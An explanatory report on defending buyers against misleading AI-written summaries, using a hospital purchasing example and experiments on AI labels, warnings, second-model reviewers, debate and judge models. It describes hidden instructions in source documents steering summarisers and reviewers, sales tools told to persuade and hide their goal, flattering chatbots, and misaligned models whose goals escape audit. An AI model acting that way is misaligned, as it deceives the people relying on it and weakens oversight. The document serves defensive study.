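If the hospital adds a badge to each summary saying its sources have passed a check, buyers will probably be more willing to follow the summary, but their decisions may or may not improve.

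Suppose 90% of summaries point to the right decision. Buyers follow 60% of the summaries without checking and read the full reports for the other 40%, where they decide correctly 95% of the time. If buyers choose which summaries to check without regard to whether they are right, overall accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 95% = 92%. If the badge raises the share that buyers follow unchecked to 80% and does nothing else, overall accuracy falls to 91%. To make up for the extra trust, the check behind the badge would have to raise the accuracy of the summaries to at least 91.25%.

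The result reverses if buyers who read the reports are less accurate than the summaries. If they decide correctly only 80% of the time, the same badge raises overall accuracy from 86% to 88%, even if the check behind it does nothing. So a control that increases trust is harmful when readers who check would be more accurate than the output, unless it also improves the output enough to compensate. The same applies to approval from an AI fact-checker, which readers may trust too much.

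A dishonest supplier makes the problem worse, because buyers can learn little from average accuracy about the contracts that the supplier targets. If every summary of a targeted contract is misleading, buyers who follow 80% of those summaries accept a third more bad contracts than buyers who follow 60%. The supplier could also provide accurate summaries of small orders for years and mislead the buyer only about a large one. By then the buyer would have good reason to trust the tool, like the students who followed a previously helpful model to a wrong answer 67% of the time.

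## Labels and warnings

A notice beside the pump summary could make the buyer less willing to accept it unchecked. It might state that an AI wrote the summary, or that the tool's maker wants the hospital to renew. Unlike a filter, a notice removes nothing useful, but it leaves all misleading sentences in place and relies on the buyer to deal with them.

### Marks that a program must obey

Software engineers use a stricter kind of label. In taint tracking, a program marks data that comes from an untrusted source, and a fixed rule stops marked data from reaching dangerous operations. The programming language Perl has an optional "taint mode" that works this way.

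Suppose the hospital's purchasing system runs in this mode and has to delete an old file whose name a model extracted from an email. Perl marks the name as tainted when it enters the program, and any path built from the name is tainted too. When the program tries to delete the file at that path, Perl stops it with an error. To go ahead, the developer has to write a check, for instance that the name contains only letters and digits, and use only the part that passes. The check may be poor, but if the developer forgets to write one, Perl blocks the deletion.

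A label on a web page provides the mark but not the rest of this system. If the buyer emails the finance director that the pumps passed their alarm test, the email won't include the label. No rule stops the buyer from signing the contract. The buyer decides what the label means and whether a check is needed.

The hospital could not copy Perl's rule, because every decision the buyer made after reading the summary would count as tainted. A notice therefore works only if it changes how people read, and some kinds of notice do this much better than others.

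| Kind of notice | Example for the pump summary | What its writer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance label | "An AI wrote this summary." | That a model produced the text |
| Purpose disclosure | "The supplier instructed this tool to win renewals." | What the system is trying to achieve |
| General warning | "AI tools may present facts selectively." | How systems of this kind go wrong |
| Source reference | "Alarm test: inspection report 4, page 2." | Which document supports each claim |

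### Who wrote it

Provenance labels seem to do very little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author. The wording was the same in each case.

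The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but it made no significant difference to their support, their rating of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it. Persuasion differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label could still have a small effect, but it probably doesn't remove more than a fifth of the persuasion. Calling the model an "expert" may also have offset some distrust.

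*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found the same in live conversations. In the study, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some saw the EU's official "AI generated" badge on a page they could not leave for ten seconds, then a banner throughout the chat. The label changed persuasion by an estimated 0.06 points, even though 97.8% later recalled it.

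In that experiment the label gave people hardly any new information, because 98% to 99% of them knew they were talking to an AI even without it. This can't fully explain the result of the earlier 2024 experiment, where only 31% of the people who read an unlabelled message thought an AI had written it. There the label gave most readers new information, yet people were persuaded about equally with or without it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, fact-based messages are credible whoever writes them.

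Labels may matter more when the reasoning is bad. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as treating tradition as proof. Each person saw either the same label on every comment or no labels.

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
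| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

The AI label did not make people noticeably stricter than no label, but the two labels that described a human as in charge made them much more lenient. People also finished about three minutes sooner under those two labels. They rated sound comments similarly under every label, which fits the finding by Gallegos and colleagues, who had corrected the factual errors in their evidence-based messages.

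Humans had written all the comments with AI assistance, so the accurate label was one of the two that made bad reasoning look better. A supplier could truthfully add "written by our clinical team with AI assistance" to a poor summary and make it more convincing.

### What it is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave another group a much fuller notice. Besides the AI badge, these people read that "this chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and that it would use facts and expert opinions to argue for a particular position, which the notice named. The notice also quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including an order not to reveal its goal.

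| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone, because its server received no information about which notice a person had seen. People who knew its purpose reported arguing against the chatbot more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative. But they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

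Halving the shift would protect some buyers but not others. Suppose again that a buyer renews whenever their confidence in the pumps is above 50. A buyer who starts at 40 would reach 52.6 without the notice and renew, but would reach only 46.3 with the notice and not renew. A buyer who starts at 45 would still reach 51.3 with the notice and renew.

It is unclear which part of the notice reduced persuasion. People may become especially suspicious when they learn that a chatbot has been told to hide its goal, and a sales tool without that instruction would have a milder notice. The researchers also chose issues on which people had been strongly persuaded in an earlier experiment, though the notice also reduced the effect in the half of those issues where people were less persuadable.

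In theory, purpose disclosure should help where a provenance label does not, because it tells the buyer whether to assume that findings missing from a summary resemble the ones included or are unfavorable. Even a perfectly rational reader would still be somewhat influenced, as was the judge in the courtroom example, who knew exactly what the prosecutor wanted.

An ebook shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues had less encouraging results. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books and marking those books as "Sponsored" together lowered the share who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%. This removed only about 15% of the chatbot's advantage over an ordinary search page.

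One possible reason is that people are used to sponsored products and don't mind choosing one they like. The notice also revealed less than the one in the political experiment, which quoted the chatbot's instructions. The stakes were low, so people had little reason to resist. Hospital buyers have much more at stake, but they also expect suppliers to promote their products, so a notice of promotion might not surprise them.

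### What is wrong with systems of this kind

A general warning describes how AI systems can mislead but makes no claim about the particular system. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a model about politics, some participants read that models make honest mistakes but "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and may emphasise one side of an issue. The first experiment covered housing policy and the second 15 topics, including immigration and the death penalty.

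Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48.1% (95% confidence interval: 36.8% to 59.5%). They did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI overall.

The reduction looks smaller in points. It averaged 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people without a warning moved on average. This is only a rough estimate, because the two averages may weight the topics differently. Some of the 8.42 points may also not be persuasion. The model argued against most people's starting views, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people give them a second time. If that happened here, the warnings removed more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

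Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got a different result with flattery in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no banner, and some saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI. Others saw the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", in some cases with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

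Both versions of the flattery warning lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their rating of its objectivity. Neither significantly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to apologise or make amends, so the advice seemed to influence them about as much as it did without a warning.

### Why the two results differ

The results may conflict less than they appear to. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that the two flattery warnings reduced people's sense of being right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations (a unit based on how much answers vary between people), but they could not rule out reductions of about 0.2. They had decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the data ruled out an effect of 0.15, and the data did not rule that out for this measure.

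The experiment also had no group that talked to a non-flattering chatbot, so it can't show how much flattery influenced people without a warning. The warnings' small effects could therefore still be a large share of that influence. For example, if flattery raised people's sense of being right by a hypothetical 0.2 standard deviations, a warning that halved this increase would have an effect of 0.1, very close to the estimates.

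If the conflict is real, the difference in tasks may explain it. In the political experiments, the model usually argued against people's views, so a suspicious person could fall back on their own reasons. A flattering model agrees with the person, who then has no opposing view to return to. This is conjecture, and some evidence is against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also included people who already agreed with their chatbot's position, and found no sign that the effect of disclosing the chatbot's purpose depended on people's initial support for the policy.

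Another possibility, suggested by Ibrahim and colleagues, is that warnings affect people's deliberate judgement of a chatbot, while flattery works by making people feel understood. This fits their data, in which warnings did not reduce that feeling, but the researchers did not test whether feeling understood caused the influence.

The wording differed too. Orchinik and Rand's warning described a possible motive for the model and a technique, selective emphasis, that people could look for. The flattery warning described a tendency, and many readers may have thought it applied to other people. People also read Orchinik and Rand's warning before they started, whereas the flattery warning was a banner above the chat. An experiment that used both warnings in both tasks could separate these explanations.

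If the hospital buyer has no preference and reads a one-sided summary, they are closer to the people in the political experiments. But if they have worked happily with the supplier for years and ask a chatbot whether renewing is sensible, they may get the same kind of agreement that the flattery warnings failed to counter.

### Which source supports each claim

Source references, unlike the other notices, give the buyer something to check. If "Alarm test passed" linked to the inspection report, the buyer could find out in a minute that the alarm had failed.

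But a link only helps if the buyer follows it, and it may increase trust even if nobody does. In the experiment with dermatology physicians described earlier, sources that seemed to support a wrong answer were associated with physicians giving up a right one. Checking a link for every sentence also wouldn't show the buyer the findings that the summary left out.

### When nobody knows the purpose

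Purpose disclosure works best when the person who writes the notice knows the system's purpose and reports it honestly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that such a notice can mislead because it depends on what the deployer (the organisation using the system) reports. They argue that the law should make these disclosures binding and open to audit.

An audit would help against a pump supplier that secretly instructed its tool to win renewals. The auditor could compare the published instructions with the ones the tool runs on. A platform that hosts many suppliers' tools could display the instructions automatically, so that the supplier could not edit them before publication.

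Neither measure would catch a hidden instruction in an inspection document for the model to praise the pumps. The tool's supplier may be honest and have instructed it to summarise neutrally. A notice that reads "This tool has no persuasive purpose" would then match the supplier's instructions but misdescribe what the model is doing. The same applies to the hidden prompts behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier.

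Disclosure is harder still when a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The goal does not appear in the model's instructions, so an auditor could not find it by reading them. Somebody would have to discover it from the model's behaviour or internal workings before anyone could disclose it.

A general warning avoids this problem because its writer doesn't need to know anything about the system. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand compared their general warning with a specific one that also revealed which side the AI would argue for. The general warning reduced attitude change by an estimated 3.23 points and the specific warning by 3.50, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.86). This is promising when nobody knows the AI's purpose. But both estimates were very uncertain, with intervals from about zero to nearly seven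 points, so a specific warning could still be considerably better.

In every one of those conversations, the model was also trying to persuade. In the hospital, the same warning would appear on every summary, and most summaries would come from tools with no hidden aim. The warning would give the buyer a general reason to be careful, but it wouldn't help them identify the one compromised summary.

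### Trust in whatever has no label

When only some items carry a warning, people find the items without one more credible. This is called the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the effect persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

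The extra trust can be reasonable and still do harm. Suppose a hospital uses 100 summarising tools. Suppliers have openly built ten of them to win renewals, attackers have compromised two, and the other 88 are neutral. With no notices, 12% of the tools work against the buyer. If the ten sales tools have to disclose their purpose, only about 2% of the remaining 90 work against the buyer. Buyers would be right to trust those 90 more than before, but they would also place more trust in the two compromised tools, which a purpose disclosure cannot expose.

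Labelling everything would avoid the contrast between labelled and unlabelled items, but it might make the label less informative. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people read human-written Airbnb profiles. Believing that an AI had written a profile lowered people's trust only when they thought the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing.

A notice can also be wrong. Mitrevska and colleagues point out that viewers who can't tell an AI-generated face from a real one have little basis for rejecting an inaccurate label. The buyer has a similar problem with a notice that discloses a summary's purpose, because the summary's wording rarely reveals what its author wanted.

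### Discounting good advice

A notice about the author or the system applies to good summaries as well as bad ones. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, an experiment with a representative sample of UK adults, found what its title describes, though the label had limited effects beyond that. <br>

Earlier experiments produced conflicting results on whether AI labels affect the perceived accuracy of content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) suggests that this may be partly because they relied on volunteers instead of representative samples. Gallegos and colleagues, who recruited volunteers online, found no significant effect.

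Extra suspicion has the opposite effect of the trust badge described earlier. It improves decisions if buyers who read the full reports are more accurate than the summaries, and worsens them if those buyers are less accurate.

The experiments with general warnings and purpose disclosures can't show which is more likely, because they measured how far people's views moved, not whether their judgements improved. Orchinik and Rand say future research should look for ways to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general, and should test how warnings affect persuasion that helps people. A health agency that disclosed its aim of raising vaccination rates might lose half its effect too. It might also lose goodwill, since people who read the purpose disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties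 against it.

These effects may also shrink as people see the notices repeatedly. People in the experiments saw a notice in one conversation, while a buyer might see the same one every working day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the effect of their notice may weaken as people get used to it.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, mostly requires provenance labels. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, a consolidated text of the provision, providers of AI systems must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect.

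Organisations that use AI systems professionally have separate duties to disclose deepfakes and to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to label the text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A superficial check, such as correcting the spelling, does not count as review, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

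The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, shortly before these duties began. In Article 50, it changed only the paragraph on codes of practice. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August had extra time to add machine-readable marks. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period ended on 2 December.

The European Commission hopes that these rules will help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI" (*Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*). The experiments give little reason to expect this from an AI label alone, at least in conversations where people already know they are talking to a machine. Labels may still be useful for other purposes, such as exposing impersonation or letting people avoid AI content.

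Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose what a system has been told to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor and explain any use of personal data to target people.

The hospital buyer might not see an AI label. The duty to tell people they are interacting with AI covers systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange, which probably excludes a summary on a web page. The duty to label text covers text published for the public, which would exclude an internal purchasing page. The summary would still need a machine-readable mark, unless a narrow exemption for some business uses applies, but the buyer can't see that mark.

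The purchasing system could read the mark, however, as Perl reads a taint mark. After the buyer views marked text, the system could hold any renewal until someone opens the inspection reports. Article 50 requires the mark but not this rule, so the hospital would have to program the rule itself.

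## Review by a second model

A notice leaves the buyer to find any problems in a summary. A second model could read every inspection report in seconds and find some of those problems first. In second-model review, another model blocks, annotates or opposes an output, or supplies evidence about it, before a person relies on it. The experiments so far suggest that people benefit most when the second model shows them passages from its sources without adding a verdict. Correct verdicts help, but people tend to follow wrong ones too.

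### Five jobs for a reviewer

| Reviewer's job | Persuasion | Selective framing | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the summary | Can stop false claims and obvious pressure | Can stop it, given the full reports | Buyers may trust whatever gets through |
| Rewrite it | Can tone it down | Can restore missing findings, or lose others | Buyers still get one smooth text to accept |
| Give a verdict on it | Can warn the buyer | Can warn the buyer, given the full reports | Adds more advice to accept unchecked |
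| Argue the other side | Supplies counterarguments | Can bring up what the summary left out | Leaves no single answer to accept |
| Fetch evidence | Lets the buyer check claims | Helps only if the search covers omissions | Leaves the conclusion to the buyer |

The problems a second model can catch depend on what it can read. If it sees only the summary, it may detect flattery or a contradiction, but it can't tell that "Alarm test passed" is false. If it also has the inspection reports, it can find the failed test and run the coverage check described earlier to look for missing findings. If it has the summarising tool's instructions as well, it could tell the buyer that the supplier wants a renewal.

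No reviewer can find automation bias in a summary, because the bias lies in how the buyer uses the text. The reviewer can only reduce or increase that bias through what it adds to the text.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, compared several of these jobs on the same task. People recruited online judged whether single sentences from Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate, and they could search the web. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled the 1,918 sentences used.

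The second model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with it.

The model alone was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and individual people were right about 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of people did significantly better. The researchers concentrated on these sentences because human judgement could add the most there.

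Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people, then rated sentences with different kinds of help. One group had no help, one saw the model's search results, and one saw those results plus the selected quotations. Six groups saw various combinations of the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two full fact-checks supporting opposite verdicts.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
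|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is estimated from the other figures. Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the model was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

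Adding the reasoning and verdict helped even more when the model was right, but it also led people to accept the model's mistakes. People also over-relied on a verdict shown with a confidence score. A verdict alone had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. The over-reliance occurred despite warnings in several places that the fact-check could be misleading. In a separate test, offering a bonus for accuracy did not reduce it.

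One likely explanation is that people who see only quotations have to reach a conclusion themselves. A model may also find the right passage but misread it, and a person who sees only the passage can still get the answer right.

Jain and colleagues then combined people and the model, using the model's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and a majority vote of people otherwise. Across all 1,918 sentences, the model alone was 87.7% accurate. The combination was 89.3% accurate when people worked unaided and 91.3% when they had the quotations. Practice may explain some of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3%, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which may slightly inflate the combined results.

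In a later wave, the quotations no longer helped. The participants had more practice by then, and their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The combined system scored 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw the quotations. On the 280 difficult sentences, showing people everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

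A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that help designed for novices will suit experienced buyers. But a buyer who compares infusion pumps only every few years may be more like the first participants, and could still benefit from quotations.

The task was also simpler than the buyer's in that each item was a single sentence that was either accurate or not. Checking the pump summary one sentence at a time would not expose its selective framing.

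A follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a similar weakness in checking piece by piece. GPT-5-mini broke questions into smaller ones and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. This helped on some factual and reading questions, but not on tasks about whether an AI was being deceptive. For a conversation about gardening, for instance, the model produced questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the adviser was behaving suspiciously.

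The follow-up also found much less benefit from combining people with a model. Across 952 test questions, the best combination was right 69.3% of the time and the model alone 68.9%, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying them. The participants were not experts, so a hospital's own specialists might add more.

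### Arguing the other side

A reviewer can also argue against the summary. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each model is meant to expose the other's errors, so that a judge who knows less than either can still choose the correct answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technical subject. One choice was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and lost interest. The researchers told people not to look anything up.

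In the basic debate condition, 92 people read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Another 80 people questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

| Condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
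| Single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |

After the debate, 19 people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. The single advocate made people much more confident but no more accurate.

The result is encouraging but modest. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so people who read a debate still did only a little better than chance. The debate group also started about ten points lower than the other group. The two groups' final scores differed by less than nine points, which could easily happen by chance in groups this small. The statistically significant improvement within the debate group (p = 0.028) is stronger evidence.

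An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a clearer difference. People's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing from a single advocate.

Debate did not help in the DeepMind study, where people who saw two opposing fact-checks scored 64.9%, compared with 67.3% for people with no help. The difference was not statistically significant. The debate prevented over-reliance when the model was wrong, but people gained nothing when it was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that some people may have ignored the debate.

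The different results have several plausible explanations. The DeepMind debate had one round, so neither side answered the other, and it contained twice as much text as the next-longest form of help. The model had not been trained to argue for both sides. The people judging the debate could also search the web, whereas those in the experiment by Carro and colleagues had only the debate to learn from. This last difference may matter most, since earlier research suggests that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge does not.

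In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions on subjects such as law and medicine, with access to an AI assistant that was right on three-quarters of them. Half the people first read arguments from a model for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on questions the assistant got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

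Debate might help the hospital buyer if they have no time to read the reports. A model arguing against renewal would have a reason to bring up the six unfavourable findings that the supplier's summary omitted. But it would also argue against renewal even if the pumps were good. The buyer would have to choose between two fluent arguments, and might give up or reject sound advice.

### Models as judges

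If people struggle to judge these arguments, a hospital might let another model decide. Carro and colleagues tested judge models that were less capable than the debaters, and debate did not consistently help the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models knew far more about the subjects than the human participants did, so they had less to learn from a debate and started with more correct answers that it could overturn.

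An explanation attached to an answer can also mislead a judge, even when there is no opponent. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, including medical scans and charts. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when no explanation was given, but 29.7% when the answer came with an ordinary explanation of why it was right. Explanations written with deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect, so an explanation can mislead a reviewer even if its author isn't trying to.

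The explanations made the models more willing to accept any answer, but did not clearly make them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rejection of correct answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%, and overall accuracy dropped by less than two points. A hospital that tested a reviewer only on overall accuracy could therefore miss a large fall in the reviewer's ability to stop bad summaries.

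Telling the models to judge conservatively raised one model's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered another's by one point. Although Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly on its own, ordinary explanations still lowered its rejection rate for wrong answers from 40.6% to 33.0%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without them, and explanations misled Luna on a second set of images.

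False reassurance seems to be a particular problem. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an automatic analysis tool. Some notes wrongly described a safety check as present, and others wrongly described one as missing. The models could have disproved either kind of note by reading the code.

One model found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes, but 64% when the notes gave false reassurance about the same operations. The drop was as large as 19 points for some other models. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it. The alarm apparently led the model to look for the check, which it then found.

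"Alarm test passed" is this kind of reassurance. A reviewer that has the inspection reports might accept the sentence without consulting them, but carefully check a claim that the alarm had failed.

Liu and Gao got better results by checking each note in a separate request and then showing the model which notes were false. In a test on new code, this raised one model's accuracy under false reassurance by 12 points. The gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant. The hospital could similarly have the reviewer check each sentence of the summary separately and also check for omissions.

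### Shared blind spots

Suppose 10% of AI-written summaries mislead, and buyers catch 40% of the misleading ones when they know nobody has reviewed them. Once a second model has approved the summaries, buyers relax and catch only 10% of the misleading ones. The hospital can choose between a reviewer whose mistakes are independent of those made by the model that wrote the summaries and one that tends to miss many of the same problems as that model.

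| Review | Misleading summaries that reach buyers | Share that buyers catch | Misleading summaries that buyers accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 6.0% |
| Independent reviewer | 2% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Reviewer with shared blind spots | 7% | 10% | 6.3% |

The second reviewer stops nearly a third of the misleading summaries, but the hospital still ends up slightly worse off. This is because buyers miss 60% of misleading summaries when there is no review and 90% of those that pass review. Review therefore helps only if the reviewer lets through fewer than two-thirds (60/90) of the misleading summaries.

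These numbers are invented, but buyers could easily catch a smaller share of the errors that remain after review. They may check less, and those errors may also be the hardest to spot.

If the system blocked summaries silently and buyers didn't know about the second reviewer, they might keep catching 40%. The reviewer would then reduce the final figure to 4.2%. Buyers might still check less carefully over time as they came across fewer mistakes.

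The two reviewers could be equally accurate overall. Suppose 10 of every 100 summaries are misleading, and each reviewer misjudges 20 of the 100. If the independent reviewer's mistakes fall at random, it passes about two misleading summaries and blocks about 18 sound ones. The other reviewer might pass seven misleading summaries and block 13 sound ones. The hospital can tell them apart only by measuring how each one handles the author's actual errors.

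Real models seem to share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In the invented example, the correlation between the author's errors and those of the reviewer with shared blind spots is about 0.42. The two measures are not directly comparable, because one concerns the size of forecasting errors and the other yes-or-no mistakes, but the example doesn't assume an unusual amount of overlap.

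Using a reviewer from a different company may help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. It also found more overlap between accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as their abilities improved. A better reviewer may therefore make fewer mistakes overall but share more of those that remain with the model that wrote the output.

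Adding copies of the same reviewer does little to improve accuracy. When Carro and colleagues increased their panels of model judges from three to seven, accuracy did not significantly improve. In panels made up of copies of one model, discussion tended to move members towards the majority view, whether or not it was right. But in seven-member panels drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given those judges different personas, so the variety of models may not explain all of the gain.

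### The reviewer's text is untrusted too

The reviewer's comments are also model output, so a buyer who reads them may be reading something wrong or hostile. A hidden instruction in an inspection document could affect both the model that writes the summary and the one that checks it. The summary could also contain a sentence meant to get the reviewer to approve it. The hospital could add a third model to check the second, but the third model's output would also be untrusted, and it might miss the same problems.

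More detailed comments don't necessarily help the buyer decide which model to believe. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. More detailed displays changed how often they followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. Overall, they rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. Since most of the advice was right, about two-thirds of their rejections were mistakes.

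Checking sources personally isn't a complete solution either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online, some with guidance from the model and some without. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

The hospital can avoid some of this regress by sending the reviewer's answer to a program. If the reviewer can only answer "pass" or "block", and the purchasing system acts on that answer, the buyer reads no text from the reviewer and can't be persuaded by it. But the reviewer can still choose wrongly, and the buyer may never learn why a summary didn't arrive.

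Another option is to use quotations, because a program can check whether a quoted passage appears word for word in its source. The DeepMind fact-checker's quotations were checked this way, so people could rely on the wording even if they distrusted the model. The purchasing system could check quotations against the inspection reports and discard any that do not match.

This check would prove that a quotation is genuine, but not that it is representative. Suppose an inspector wrote, "The alarm test passed at full charge but failed on a low battery." The reviewer could quote only the first half of the sentence, and the program would accept it. Showing the inspector's whole finding would fix this example, but the reviewer would still choose which findings the buyer sees.

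## Friction and limits on the decision

A genuine quotation doesn't help a buyer who clicks "renew" without reading it. The hospital can respond with friction or a decision-side check. Friction is a deliberate step or delay that makes the buyer think or check before acting, such as a box that asks for a reason. A decision-side check is a rule about the action itself, such as a purchasing system that holds every order above £50,000 until the finance director signs. Friction fails if the buyer still doesn't think. The £50,000 rule applies even then, but it doesn't improve the buyer's judgement.

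### How friction should work

Doctors and pilots used checklists and enforced pauses long before they had AI advice. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision and push the person to analyse the problem.

A buyer who decides before seeing the advice can compare it with their own view, and any disagreement gives them a reason to look more closely. A forced delay gives buyers time to form their own view. Having to write down a reason makes them look for support, and they may notice that there isn't any.

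In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the experiment that most later work starts from. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a swap, but in a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient. Some people immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for it.

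| Condition | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Immediate suggestion | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Compared with having no AI, wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 points when they saw it immediately and by 22 points with forcing. Forcing also led people to follow wrong suggestions a quarter less often. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

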